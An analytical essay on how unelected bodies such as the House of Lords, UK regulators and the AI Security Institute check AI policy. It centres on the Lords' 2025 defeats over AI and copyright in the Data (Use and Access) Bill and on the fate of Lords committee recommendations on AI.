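# Unelected expert bodies as the main check on AI policy: their record, and what it implies for oversight of advanced AI

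## What a check on AI policy is, and which unelected bodies provide one

AI policy means the laws, rules, spending and official decisions by which a state promotes, uses or restrains artificial intelligence. It includes a statute on chatbots, a police force's purchase of face-recognition cameras, and a minister's decision to leave AI companies alone. Elected politicians make or answer for most of these decisions, but much of the close examination comes from unelected people. Some sit in appointed upper houses of parliament, some run regulators, and some are scientists whom governments have hired since 2023 to test advanced AI models. The United Kingdom has all of these and the fullest record of their work.

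A check on AI policy is a body's ability to make someone else's decision about AI better informed, slower, conditional or impossible. A minister who reconsiders a decision of her own accord is not a check on herself, and neither is a company that drops a risky product after reading its own test results.

### Scrutinising governments and supervising companies

A check on AI policy can mean scrutiny of a government's AI proposals or supervision of the companies that build AI. Scrutinizing a government requires procedural powers, such as the right to amend a bill or question a minister. Supervising companies requires access to models and records, and the power to penalize firms that refuse it. Very few bodies have the powers to do both.

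A second chamber, the upper house of a parliament, scrutinises the government. Voters directly elect the members of some, as in the United States, and local politicians mostly choose the members of others, as in France. The UK's House of Lords is unelected. Its members, called peers, revise bills sent to them by the elected House of Commons. In a debate on 4 June 2026, one peer argued for putting a set of AI principles into law, for responsible AI officers in businesses, and for labelling to help artists whose work AI companies had used without consent or payment (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Ministers answer such debates, but AI companies can ignore them.

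Joint committees of peers and MPs follow the same pattern. The Joint Committee on Human Rights gathered more than 70 pieces of written evidence and held ten hearings for *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), with major technology firms among the witnesses. It made its recommendations to the government, which has two months to respond but no duty to agree.

Independent regulators are public authorities that have legal powers over companies and take individual decisions without direction from ministers. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government's AI testing institute would get statutory powers. The minister Feryal Clark replied that existing expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems "at the point of use" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Under that approach, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants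 answers to the financial regulator, and a social network that uses AI answers to Ofcom, the communications regulator. The company that trained the underlying model may answer to neither. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that many regulators were responsible for some AI harms but that no single body co-ordinated them.

Regulators cannot extend their own powers. Westminster Brief reproduces an exchange from May 2026 in which a minister told MPs that the government had taken powers in the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to bring unregulated chatbots within the rules. Until Parliament passed that Act, regulators could do little about those chatbots except raise concerns. Regulators do sometimes act against the state, and the UK's data-protection regulator can investigate a police force as readily as a company. But it oversees how the force handles personal data, and cannot block a bill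 that lets the force buy the software it uses.

AI safety institutes fit neither job neatly. They are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks, usually without the power to compel or punish. The UK founded the first in November 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar organisations in ten countries besides the UK.

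AISI examines companies' AI systems and informs ministers, but it cannot give companies orders, and its job does not include judging ministers' policies. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), a statement to Parliament, AI minister Kanishka Narayan described its purposes as understanding the most advanced systems scientifically, working with developers on security before release, and grounding government policy in independent evidence. The elected MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see new models before release, learn of incidents, or get any action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's.

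Voting on legislation and examining models are separate jobs, so unelected experts may be the main check on AI policy in one and not in the other. Peers can defeat a bad clause without learning anything about a model, and researchers who find a dangerous flaw in a model have no vote on the clause.

### Frontier AI and pre-deployment testing

The institutes exist because of frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term excludes programs that do only one thing, such as play chess, however well they do it. A model can lose the label without changing, when better models appear, and this makes the term awkward to use in a rule.

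In the United States, under the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an unelected official, the director of the National Security Agency, determines when an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model". Agencies are to build a process for measuring how good models are at cyber operations, but it will be classified, so the public cannot inspect the test. A model could presumably qualify on its hacking skill alone, while one that excelled at biology but was poor at hacking might not.

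In pre-deployment testing, outsiders examine a model before its developer releases it. The AI Security Institute says its researchers test how much a model could help someone carry out a cyber attack, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, how reliably it behaves as its makers intend, and whether it could copy itself or evade control. They also test models after launch. "Deployment" here normally means release to customers or the public, but a developer's own staff may use a model before then. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee counts weak controls on that internal use as a separate gap.

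Access for these tests is voluntary in both countries. The American order calls for a framework that lets developers give the government a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and the section cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Officials finalised the framework in August 2026, but in September CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that they had not published it.

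The British arrangement was fragile because AISI had no legal right to the models. That same month, Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI had no legal means of objecting, and regained access after 17 days.

### Four powers

An unelected body can affect a decision through the power to advise, delay, compel or stop. Each of these four powers corresponds to one part of the definition of a check. Advice makes a decision better informed, for instance, and delay makes it slower. The examples that follow are invented.

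Advising means giving a decision-maker information or a recommendation that they are free to ignore. Suppose an institute's researchers find that a new model gives usable instructions for disabling a water-treatment plant, and they write to the minister. The minister may call the company, or may file the letter and do nothing.

A body with the power to delay can postpone a decision but not settle it. For example, ministers might introduce a bill with a clause allowing hospitals to share patient records with AI developers. The upper house strikes out the clause, the lower house restores it, and the exchange takes four months. The clause still becomes law, but by then patients' groups have read it and the minister has added a right to opt out.

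To compel is to use legal authority to demand information or access, or to impose a fine. A regulator might order the maker of a tutoring chatbot to hand over its safety records within 28 days, then fine the firm £2 million when it provides only half of them. A rich enough company can pay the fine and carry on as before.

Because of that possibility, the power to stop belongs in a separate class. A body with this power can forbid an action outright. For example, a licensing authority could refuse to let a developer release a model until the developer fixes a fault.

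The powers work better in combination. An institute that could compel access to a model would also give better advice about it, because the quality of the advice depends on that access. A body with the power to stop a model also needs a risk threshold, meaning a level of estimated danger at which a model must be delayed, changed or stopped. Without one, its officials have to improvise each time. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The first is the lack of risk thresholds, and another is the lack of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee thinks the government, accountable to Parliament, must decide which risks to accept.

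American legislators have begun to draft bills that would grant stronger powers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three that were before Congress in December 2026, none of which is law. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI, now an advisory institute, require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, which would make the institute much more like a regulator.

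### How people get in, how they leave, and who pays

The table describes the British form of each family of bodies. These forms vary in other countries, and the table excludes elected upper houses such as the US Senate.

| | Second chamber (House of Lords) | Independent regulator (such as Ofcom) | AI safety institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people get in | Mostly by party nomination or on the recommendation of an appointments commission; some bishops sit by virtue of office | Ministers typically appoint the board; the regulator hires its staff | The government hires staff and chooses the leaders |
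| How they can be removed | Long absence, a prison sentence of more than a year, or expulsion by the House | Board terms expire; ministers can usually dismiss early only on grounds such as misconduct | As with other government staff; ministers can also move or reorganise the institute |
| Who pays | Taxpayers; most peers draw a daily allowance in place of a salary | Fees from regulated firms, taxpayers, or both | Taxpayers, through a government department |
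| Advise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delay | Yes, for most bills | Sometimes, where a firm must wait for approval or an investigation | No legal power, though a company may choose to wait |
| Compel | Can summon witnesses; cannot fine companies | Yes | No |
| Stop | Very rarely, and only for government measures | Sometimes, within its own field | No |

No column has a plain "yes" in every row. Peers can delay a minister's bill but have almost no power over companies. Regulators have the strongest powers over companies, but each can use them only within its own field. AISI's specialists know the most about frontier models but have the least authority over them.

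### Unelected, expert and independent

Being unelected, being expert and being independent are separate properties, though easily confused, and each of the British bodies has a different mix of them.

In the House of Lords, for example, parties put forward lists of people to add to their numbers, and a departing prime minister may recommend honours for politicians, political advisers and other supporters (House of Lords, 2021). The House of Lords Appointments Commission recommends the non-party members. It also vets the parties' nominees for propriety, but not for expertise in machine learning or any other subject. Some peers are distinguished scientists, lawyers or engineers, while others were appointed for their service to a party.

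Experience of working in the House of Lords is also a kind of expertise. According to the House of Lords Library, the government announced in May 2026 that 26 former hereditary members, who had owed their seats to inherited titles, would receive life peerages. Their supporters based their case on the members' experience as legislators. That experience helps a peer spot a badly drafted clause, but it won't help much in a dispute about whether a safety test was sound.

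Yet a party appointee with no technical knowledge can be very independent. Peers usually keep their seats for life, according to *Lords Temporal*, part of Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure. The prime minister who appointed them cannot take the seats back. In *How can someone be removed from the House of Lords?*, written for the Electoral Reform Society, Lawless (2026) objects that this leaves peers virtually immune from democratic accountability, the duty to explain oneself to people who can impose consequences. She is right that voters have no say, but the same security lets a peer vote against her own party's AI bill without fear of losing her seat.

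The AI Security Institute (AISI), by contrast, has the expertise but sits inside the government it advises. Before it changed department in 2026, it reported more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, and its scientific leaders had run teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Few public bodies can match that knowledge. In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the department that housed AISI and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The same reorganisation created an AI Taskforce to drive the government's AI strategy. By September Jade Leung was both AISI's vice-chair and the taskforce's security adviser, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

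Advisers close to ministers get a hearing that outsiders may not, which is a decent argument for this closeness. AISI's directors can address the head of government directly, as they did in de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). But when Narayan calls AISI's evidence "independent", the word can only mean independent of the companies, not of ministers. Even its independence from the companies is qualified, because AISI sees unreleased models by their consent. A body's protection on paper may also differ from its freedom in practice.

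Not every unelected body is made up of experts. The members of a citizens' assembly, for example, are chosen by lottery from the general public. They hear evidence, make recommendations and then disband.

Several other institutions influence AI policy but don't belong to the three families. Courts can overturn a government decision or penalise a company, but judges must wait for someone to bring a case and then decide it by existing law. Citizens' assemblies normally consider a single question and then disband, and governments need not follow their recommendations. Private evaluators, such as the British firm Apollo Research, are businesses or charities that test models and have no public authority of their own, although two of the three American bills would give independent verification organisations a formal role. International scientific panels, like the one the United Nations has set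 up on AI, summarise evidence for many governments but have no power over them.

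## The power to delay: the House of Lords and the Data (Use and Access) Bill

In the first half of 2025 the House of Lords defeated the government five times over whether companies that train AI models should have to reveal which copyrighted works they use. Ministers had introduced the Data (Use and Access) Bill for other purposes, such as helping customers share their bank data and mapping underground pipes and cables. Peers added clauses on AI and copyright, MPs removed them, and the two Houses spent a month sending the bill back and forth before they agreed.

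### How peers can hold up a bill

Both Houses must approve the same text before a bill becomes law. When one House changes a bill, the other can accept the change, reject it and give a reason, or propose different wording, called an amendment in lieu. The bill passes between the Houses until they agree, a stage known as ping-pong. A House can also "insist", or refuse to back down. If both Houses insist and neither offers new wording, the whole bill falls. This is called double insistence, and it almost never happens because each side has a lot to lose.

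MPs can cut the argument short when a Lords amendment would cost public money. The Commons claims the final say over taxation and public spending, known as financial privilege, and its presiding officer rules on whether an amendment would incur such a cost. MPs may still accept the amendment. If they reject it, they give the cost as their only reason, and by convention peers then drop that wording, though they may send back a different amendment.

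The Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949 limit how long the House of Lords can delay a bill. A bill can become law without the Lords' consent if the Commons passes it in two successive sessions, with at least a year between its Commons second reading in the first session and its final passage by the Commons in the second. The War Crimes Bill became law this way in the 1990–91 session after peers had voted it down (Hansard, 1991).

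Ministers could not have used the Parliament Acts to pass the data bill without the Lords' consent. The Acts cover only bills that the Commons has passed and sent to the Lords, and this one began in the Lords (hence the "HL" after its title). If it had fallen, ministers could have introduced a new version in the Commons, but the timetable in the Acts would have started only then. Peers therefore had more leverage than usual. The technology minister in the Lords, Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, answered that the elected House should prevail wherever a bill starts, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament. Most peers accept that constitutional principle, but no statute would have enforced it here.

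The last restraint is also a convention. Since 1945 peers have not voted down, or wrecked by amendment, a government bill that carries out a promise in the governing party's manifesto. Jones pointed out that the data bill delivered several such promises. Baroness Kidron, who led the revolt, also cited a manifesto. According to Parallel Parliament, she told peers that Labour, while in opposition, had promised the creative industries that it would "support, maintain and promote" the country's strong copyright regime. The convention does not stop peers adding a clause to a bill, but it would have made rejecting this one very hard to defend.

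### Five defeats over AI and copyright

The dispute began on 17 December 2024, when the government opened a consultation. Under existing law, a developer that copies a work in the UK to train a model generally needs a licence from the copyright owner. Ministers proposed an exception that would let developers copy works unless the owner had opted out, as Berry and Huang explain in a note for the law firm Linklaters. Many artists objected that they would have to find out which developers were copying their work and then ask them to stop.

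Kidron, a film director and crossbencher (a peer who belongs to no party group), used the data bill, which was already in the Lords, to force the issue. Her first package of amendments would have made AI companies explicitly subject to UK copyright law, required them to be transparent, and created a procedure for redress, according to The Independent's *Government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI data scraping*. Peers passed it by 19 votes. Government MPs removed it in committee in March, and a Liberal Democrat attempt to restore it failed in May, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*.

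Ping-pong proper followed. The table gives each Lords defeat and the Commons' answer to it.

| Lords vote | What peers wanted | Commons reply |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January: 145–126 | AI firms bound by UK copyright law, with transparency and redress | Removed in March; attempt to restore it lost 287–88 in May |
| 12 May: 272–125 | Disclosure rules within 12 months, enforced by fines (amendment 49B) | 14 May: rejected 297–168, on grounds of cost |
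| 19 May: 287–118 | Disclosure rules within six months of a government report, with enforcement optional (49D) | 22 May: rejected 195–124, on grounds of cost |
| 2 June: 242–116 | A ministerial statement and a draft bill within three months of the report (49F) | 3 June: rejected 317–185, as unnecessary and inappropriate |
| 4 June: 221–116 | Insistence on 49F | 10 June: 303–189 for the government's own alternative |

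The rise in Kidron's support between January and May came mostly from Conservative peers. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), which lists how each peer voted, shows 22 Conservatives backing her in January. On 12 May, 156 did, according to UK Parliament. That increase of 134 is larger than the rise in her total vote.

Kidron's wording grew weaker each time, and the rules on financial privilege explain much of the change. UK Parliament's *Marshalled List of Motions to be Moved on Consideration of Commons Amendments* sets out every version. The strongest, Amendment 49B, would have required ministers to make regulations covering any AI service with a significant number of British users, wherever its owner was based. Companies would have had to publish information about their training data, give copyright owners a way to identify every work of theirs in it, and name each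 bot that collected material from websites, along with its purpose and the company responsible for it.

Chris Bryant, the data protection minister, gave MPs several reasons to reject the amendment (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He said that the bill had never been about AI or copyright, and that he did not want to legislate on the subject piecemeal. He also argued that the amendment would do nothing for artists for months, and that disclosure rules were pointless without a proper enforcement system, which needed its own bill. Yet he admitted some sympathy with the amendment, because individual illustrators, unlike Getty Images, could not afford to go to court.

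None of that went into the formal reply, because the presiding officer had ruled that the amendment would cost public money. So Kidron proposed 49D, which left out the section on bots and made enforcement provisions in the regulations optional, replacing the "must" in 49B with "may". It also moved the deadline to after the government's own report on the subject. This answered the complaint that peers were pre-empting the consultation.

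The chair ruled that 49D engaged financial privilege too. Sir John Whittingdale, a Conservative MP, asked how it could when it contained no spending commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Business of the House*. Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025) reproduces a different objection from the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, who said that the amendment gave him powers without saying how to use them, that his successors might use them quite differently, and that Parliament ought to settle such things itself. He also complained that it included no powers of enforcement, although ministers had criticised 49B a week earlier for demanding enforcement in the wrong bill.

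Kyle's point about open-ended powers was still a good one. Peers never worked out in detail what a useful disclosure would look like for a model trained on billions of web pages, or how a small company could afford to produce one. Every version until then left those questions to ministers.

Amendment 49F did not require any regulations, so MPs could no longer reject it on grounds of cost and had to object on the merits. They wrote that the ministerial statement was unnecessary because a report was already coming, and that it was wrong to make a minister publish draft legislation within three months. Because the Commons had not relied on financial privilege this time, convention left peers free to insist on the amendment, and they did so on 4 June.

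Jones had warned peers that this risked collapsing the bill, which included help for bereaved parents and victims of deepfakes. Kidron, who had campaigned for the bereaved parents' clauses, replied that the Commons could still accept her amendment, offer another in its place, or insist on its position and lose the bill. She was right about the procedure, and six days later the Commons voted to offer a substitute, by 303 to 189 according to TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill* (2025). But Jones's warning had some basis, because another flat refusal by peers after that vote could have brought the bill down.

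Kidron had already promised to accept whatever the Commons did next. Lord Berkeley of Knighton, a composer, proposed one more amendment, which would have written into copyright law a duty for anyone who trained a model for British users on copyright works without a licence to publish a statement identifying those works. It needed no regulations, and owners would have enforced their rights in court at their own expense. According to Westminster Brief, a supporter argued in the debate that this respected the Commons' control over money.

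This version was arguably the best drafted, but it came too late. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, blamed the government for the stand-off but repeated that his party wanted to avoid protracted disagreement with the elected House, according to Parallel Parliament. On 11 June the Lords accepted the government's text, and the bill became law on 19 June.

### What peers asked for and what they got

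Set beside the final Act, 49B shows how much peers gave up.

| Amendment 49B (12 May) | The Act |
|---|---|
| Regulations within 12 months making AI providers publish information on their training data | A government report within nine months, with proposals on disclosure |
| A way for owners to identify each of their works | No equivalent duty |
| The name, owner and purpose of every bot | Proposals on controlling and enforcing access to works, including by web crawlers |
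| Powers to investigate and fine | Proposals on enforcement, including by a regulator |
| Application to foreign companies with British users | Proposals that also deal with AI systems developed abroad |
| Nothing on economic effects | An economic impact assessment within nine months, and a progress statement within six |

Everything in the left-hand column down to the last row would have bound companies. The clauses that resulted, in the right-hand column, bind only ministers, and only to publish documents.

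The government had already offered the impact assessment and the report, with a 12-month deadline, in its own amendments of early May, before ping-pong began. In the later rounds ministers made modest additions. They cut the deadline to nine months, widened the report to cover enforcement and foreign systems, promised the progress statement, and set up working groups for the two industries and for parliamentarians. Jones told peers that the final text was the same as the one she had offered on 4 June, so the fifth defeat, which took the bill closest to collapse, did not change the wording of the Act.

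### What the government published in March 2026

The nine months ended on 18 March 2026, and ministers published both documents that day. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed a consultation that drew 11,520 responses (Wilkins, 2026, *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament*). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard called the report "essentially a pause and reset". The government said it would not change copyright law yet, and it no longer preferred the exception with an opt-out that it had favoured 15 months earlier.

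The economic assessment was less than peers might have hoped for. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered an "illustration" of each option's likely costs and benefits and listed areas where officials still needed evidence. The courts had not settled matters either. In Getty Images' widely watched case against the AI company Stability AI, Getty dropped many of the most interesting claims at trial, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) expected any appeal to take many months.

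Ministers had abandoned the change that artists feared, at least for the time being, but had not adopted the disclosure duty that peers had voted for. A songwriter who suspected in March 2026 that a company had trained a model on her work had the same rights as in January 2025, and it was just as hard for her to find out whether she was right.

The law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright* credits pressure from peers for the duty to publish the report, which seems right, since ministers put the duty in the bill only after the January defeat. The retreat from the opt-out is harder to attribute to the Lords. Kyle told MPs on 22 May 2025 that he no longer believed an opt-out could bring the two sides together, and that he regretted having named a preferred option so early. Sir Julian Lewis, a Conservative MP, suggested that without the upper House Kyle might not have felt the need to come and say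 so. According to Lewis (2025), in *DSIT*, Kyle acknowledged the point.

But newspapers had reported the same change of position weeks earlier, and by then the consultation had brought in thousands of replies and famous musicians were campaigning in public. The opt-out was never in the data bill, so peers could not remove it, but they could keep ministers answering questions about it from January to June. Based on the dates, I would give the Lords most of the credit for the report and a share, probably a minor one, for the retreat.

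### What usually becomes of a Lords defeat

The Lords defeated the government five times on this bill, but every disputed clause was overturned. Whether that outcome is typical depends on how one counts. *What happens when the Lords defeat the Government?* (Ridley-Castle, 2024) discusses one of the cases electoral reformers point to, the Safety of Rwanda Bill, which became law in April 2024 after peers won seven votes against the government.

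The most systematic work on Lords defeats comes from the Constitution Unit at University College London, where Meg Russell leads research on Parliament. The Constitution Unit (2019) keeps a record of every government defeat in the Lords since 2005. *The Policy Impact of Defeats in the House of Lords*, a 2008 article by Russell and Maria Sciara, traced defeats beyond the next Commons vote to their lasting effect on policy. It found that MPs did not routinely reverse the defeats and that the government substantially accepted many of them, including some on key policies.

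Government defeats in the Lords had mixed results even before 1999, when a reform removed most hereditary peers and left no party with a majority. The 1991 list in Hansard records the outcome of individual defeats. The Commons reversed every defeat on some bills, such as those on the health service and social security, and peers gave way. MPs let a defeat on the British Technology Group bill stand, and on child support they proposed their own wording, which peers accepted. On criminal justice, MPs reversed two of three defeats and proposed new wording for the other.

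Russell and Sciara also tested which factors were associated with a Lords "win" and found that the size of the majority against the government made no significant difference. The copyright dispute fits that finding fairly well. The narrowest defeat, by 19 votes in January, came before the largest concession, the promise of a report and an impact assessment. The widest defeat, by 169 votes on 19 May, led to a second rejection three days later, though Kyle announced his working groups in that debate.

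A government's willingness to bargain may matter more. *Examining last session's record-breaking number of government defeats* (Anderson, 2022) attributes the record 128 defeats of 2021–22 partly to Boris Johnson's controversial programme and partly to his government's refusal to compromise when earlier governments would have. Many defeats can therefore mean that peers are getting less of what they want. By the article's method, the data bill would probably rank as a partial loss, because peers failed on their main demand but won some lesser ones.

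### Scrutiny or obstruction

Supporters of the Lords can argue that peers gave the bill scrutiny that a large Commons majority would not. On 22 May MPs had one hour for the whole debate, and Kyle spoke for 33 minutes. The Labour MP Polly Billington pressed him to take a reserve power over disclosure, then voted with the government. Beyond the Vote's *Data Use and Access Bill* (2025) records only two Labour MPs voting against him that day. Peers had by then spent more than 38 hours on the bill, as the government's chief whip reminded them in Westminster Brief's *Arrangement of Business* (2025). Ministers had also named a preferred option before they had a full assessment of its economic effects, and the January defeat helped to correct that.

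Critics can say that during these months an unelected House, lobbied by one industry, held up a bill that elected MPs had repeatedly backed. Sir Elton John and Sir Paul McCartney publicly supported the campaign, and trade bodies provided much of its language. Some of the leading peers earned their living in the arts. The Commons rejected Kidron's proposals in five votes. Camrose conceded that businesses with no stake in copyright were meanwhile waiting for the rest of the bill. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the disclosure rules would limit access to data and thwart the bill's purpose, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Lords amend DUAB to require transparency in relation to AI models*.

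The lobbying charge is true, but it cuts both ways. Kidron accused ministers of listening to Silicon Valley, and BBC's *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives* reported the accusation. AI companies had easy access to ministers, whereas the peers' campaign had to make its case in public and in recorded votes. The delay was also short. Bryant himself described the bill as being in its third iteration, so one month of ping-pong was a small part of its history. And the Commons got its way on every clause in dispute, which is hard to square with the idea of an unelected House overruling an elected one. (Whether voters ought to be able to punish peers for such a campaign is a separate matter.)

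Peers knew a great deal about film, music and parliamentary tactics, but much less about training AI models. Lord Tarassenko, an Oxford engineering professor who has worked on neural networks, voted for Kidron's package in January and against her on 12 May and 2 June. The division lists don't record why, and one peer's votes prove little, but they are a reason not to treat a large majority in the Lords as a technical judgment. Most of the votes in that majority came from party members, and the pressure ended soon after the Conservative front bench made clear that it would not prolong the dispute.

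Peers had more success with a less contested AI question in the same bill. Baroness Owen, a Conservative, pushed to criminalise creating intimate deepfakes of adults without consent, or asking others to create them. The Ministry of Justice argued with her over the drafting, and she accepted the government's version of one offence. Peers then added, with ministers' support, a duty to review how the "reasonable excuse" defence works in practice. Bryant told MPs he did not think the measure would have been in the bill without her. Labour had promised in its manifesto to ban such images, so she was pressing ministers to do something they already wanted to do, but sooner and with better drafting.

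## The power to advise: committee reports and other second chambers

Most of peers' work on AI has not involved voting on bills. Since 2018, House of Lords committees have written long reports on AI in the British economy, AI in weapons, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Committees can recommend anything, but ministers don't have to accept any of it. The fair way to judge the power to advise is to track what happened to particular recommendations over a few years.

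### From inquiry to debate

A select committee is a small group of members the House appoints to examine a subject. The Communications and Digital Committee continues from year to year and chooses its own inquiries. The House set up the 2018 committee on AI and the 2023 committee on weapons for one inquiry each, and both disbanded after reporting.

Committee members invite written evidence and question witnesses in public, usually with an academic to advise them. They agree a report, the government has about two months to reply in writing, and a debate follows. The Lords AI committee published its report on 16 April 2018 and ministers replied on 28 June, after which the House could schedule a debate, according to UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018).

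The House normally debates a report on a motion to "take note" of it, such as the one Lord Lisvane, chair of the weapons committee, moved on 19 April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Passing the motion commits nobody to anything. Ministers have to reply, but they need not agree, and there is no penalty for a late or empty reply.

A disbanded committee cannot object to the government's reply to its report, so the Lords Liaison Committee, which oversees the other committees, sometimes revisits old reports. In 2020 it followed up the AI report with *No room for complacency*. Ministers replied in *Government response to AI in the UK* (2021), and peers debated the matter 15 months later.

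### The 2018 report: agreement that cost ministers little

The AI committee, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones, called its report *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* Ministers were "broadly supportive", according to WiredGov's *Government’s response to the Lords Select Committee AI report* (2018), but they mostly pointed to work already under way, such as setting up a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and an Office for AI. They were more reserved about transparency because they thought that too much emphasis on explaining algorithms might deter developers, and that deep learning systems could be prohibitively difficult to explain.

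When peers finally debated the follow-up in May 2022, the minister, Lord Parkinson, said the government had since produced a National AI Strategy, funded 2,500 postgraduate conversion courses in AI, and run pilots of data trusts, in which trustees manage data for the people it concerns (Hansard, *AI in the UK (Liaison Committee Report)*, 2022). Peers had supported data trusts and more training, but so had an independent review that ministers commissioned in 2017, before the committee reported, which makes it hard to give the Lords much credit for either.

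The committee's best-known proposal was a code of five ethical principles for all sectors. Four years later Parkinson told peers that the government was still considering whether it needed cross-cutting principles. Ministers settled on five of their own in a March 2023 White Paper and asked regulators to apply them without any new law. In effect they adopted a weaker version of the committee's idea, five years after it was proposed. In June 2026 a Conservative peer, Lord Holmes of Richmond, was still asking them to put principles into statute.

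### The weapons report: refused on definitions, heard on ethics

Lisvane's committee published *Proceed with Caution*, its report on autonomous weapons, on 1 December 2023. These weapons can find and attack targets with little or no human involvement. The government had promised to be ambitious, safe and responsible, but the committee found that aspiration "has not lived up to reality", according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*. The Ministry of Defence's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) answered the recommendations one at a time, so it is unusually easy to see which ones the government accepted.

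| What peers asked for | The ministry's answer, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Official definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | No |
| Annual figures for defence spending on AI | No figures yet, because AI costs are hard to separate from those of wider programmes |
| Training that lets operators override a system | Yes, though operators need less technical knowledge than engineers |
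| Plans for responsible standards at every stage of a weapon's life | Yes, with a rulebook to follow shortly |
| Leadership of efforts to ban AI in nuclear command and control | A restated promise that humans will keep political control of British nuclear weapons |
| Swift agreement on an international instrument | Existing humanitarian law is enough, and the UN's expert group is the right forum |
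| Publication of the AI ethics panel's membership, agendas and minutes | Membership, terms of reference and past minutes to appear shortly |

The ministry's objection to a definition was tactical. It argued that campaigners would use any official definition as the starting point for a treaty banning certain weapons, that the ban might cover systems that could act alone but that commanders never allowed to do so, and that adversaries would ignore it. This is a serious argument against a bad treaty, but it doesn't answer the committee's point that other states had adopted flexible definitions and that Britain could not make meaningful policy without a definition. The 2018 committee had also failed to persuade ministers to change their definition.

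According to Computer Weekly, some peers in the April debate wanted much more caution, while others wanted less restraint so that Britain could get ahead of its adversaries.

The Ministry of Defence did keep its promises on governance. It had issued the rulebook internally by the time its ethics panel met in May 2024, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024), and it published the first part that November as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). The ministry reports that each part of the organisation then nominated a senior officer responsible for AI. The rulebook was already in preparation when the committee of peers reported, so the committee's clearest gain is public access to the ethics panel's minutes. The panel had met six times since 2021, but its minutes came out only after the committee complained.

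Little else moved as fast as peers wanted. The ministry had told them the UN group would formulate elements of an international instrument by 2025. The group adopted the report of its 2024–26 sessions on 4 September 2026, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). In Britain, *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) was still raising concerns about human control that November.

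The committee's central demand was human control, and a speech in the Lords in June 2026 showed how hard that is to secure. Baroness Antrobus, a Labour peer, described a US strike in March on a primary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people. By her account, people had built a system that made 1,000 decisions an hour, too fast for anyone to check that the target was legitimate, so a failure to update its target database became lethal. The minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replied with the ministry's 2024 phrase, "context-appropriate human involvement", which does not specify how much time a human needs for the involvement to count.

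### The 2024 report as a test of foresight

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI* on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 expert witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written evidence. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge advised the committee. Its members aimed to look three years ahead, so later readers can check their forecasts.

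The committee warned first of regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to favour the interests of the industry they oversee. Developers of open models, which anyone can download, and of closed models, which stay on the company's computers, were each seeking rules that suited them. Officials who lacked technical knowledge might rely on a small group of company experts, whose advice could lead to safety rules that shut out smaller rivals. The committee wanted ministers to make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy, and asked the technology department and the new AI Safety Institute to be more open about their governance.

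They also judged that the government had turned "too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety". Their first reason was that Britain could not shape international norms through safety expertise alone, and would come to depend on foreign companies if it neglected its own industry. Their second was that the most immediate danger came from language models making existing crimes, from cyber attacks to disinformation, easier and cheaper. They thought a catastrophe, which they put at more than 1,000 British deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, was unlikely within three years, though they would not rule it out. They called wider fears for human survival "exaggerated".

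Yet the same members pointed out that there were no agreed warning signs of a catastrophe. They recommended mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models and called it "naïve" to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms.

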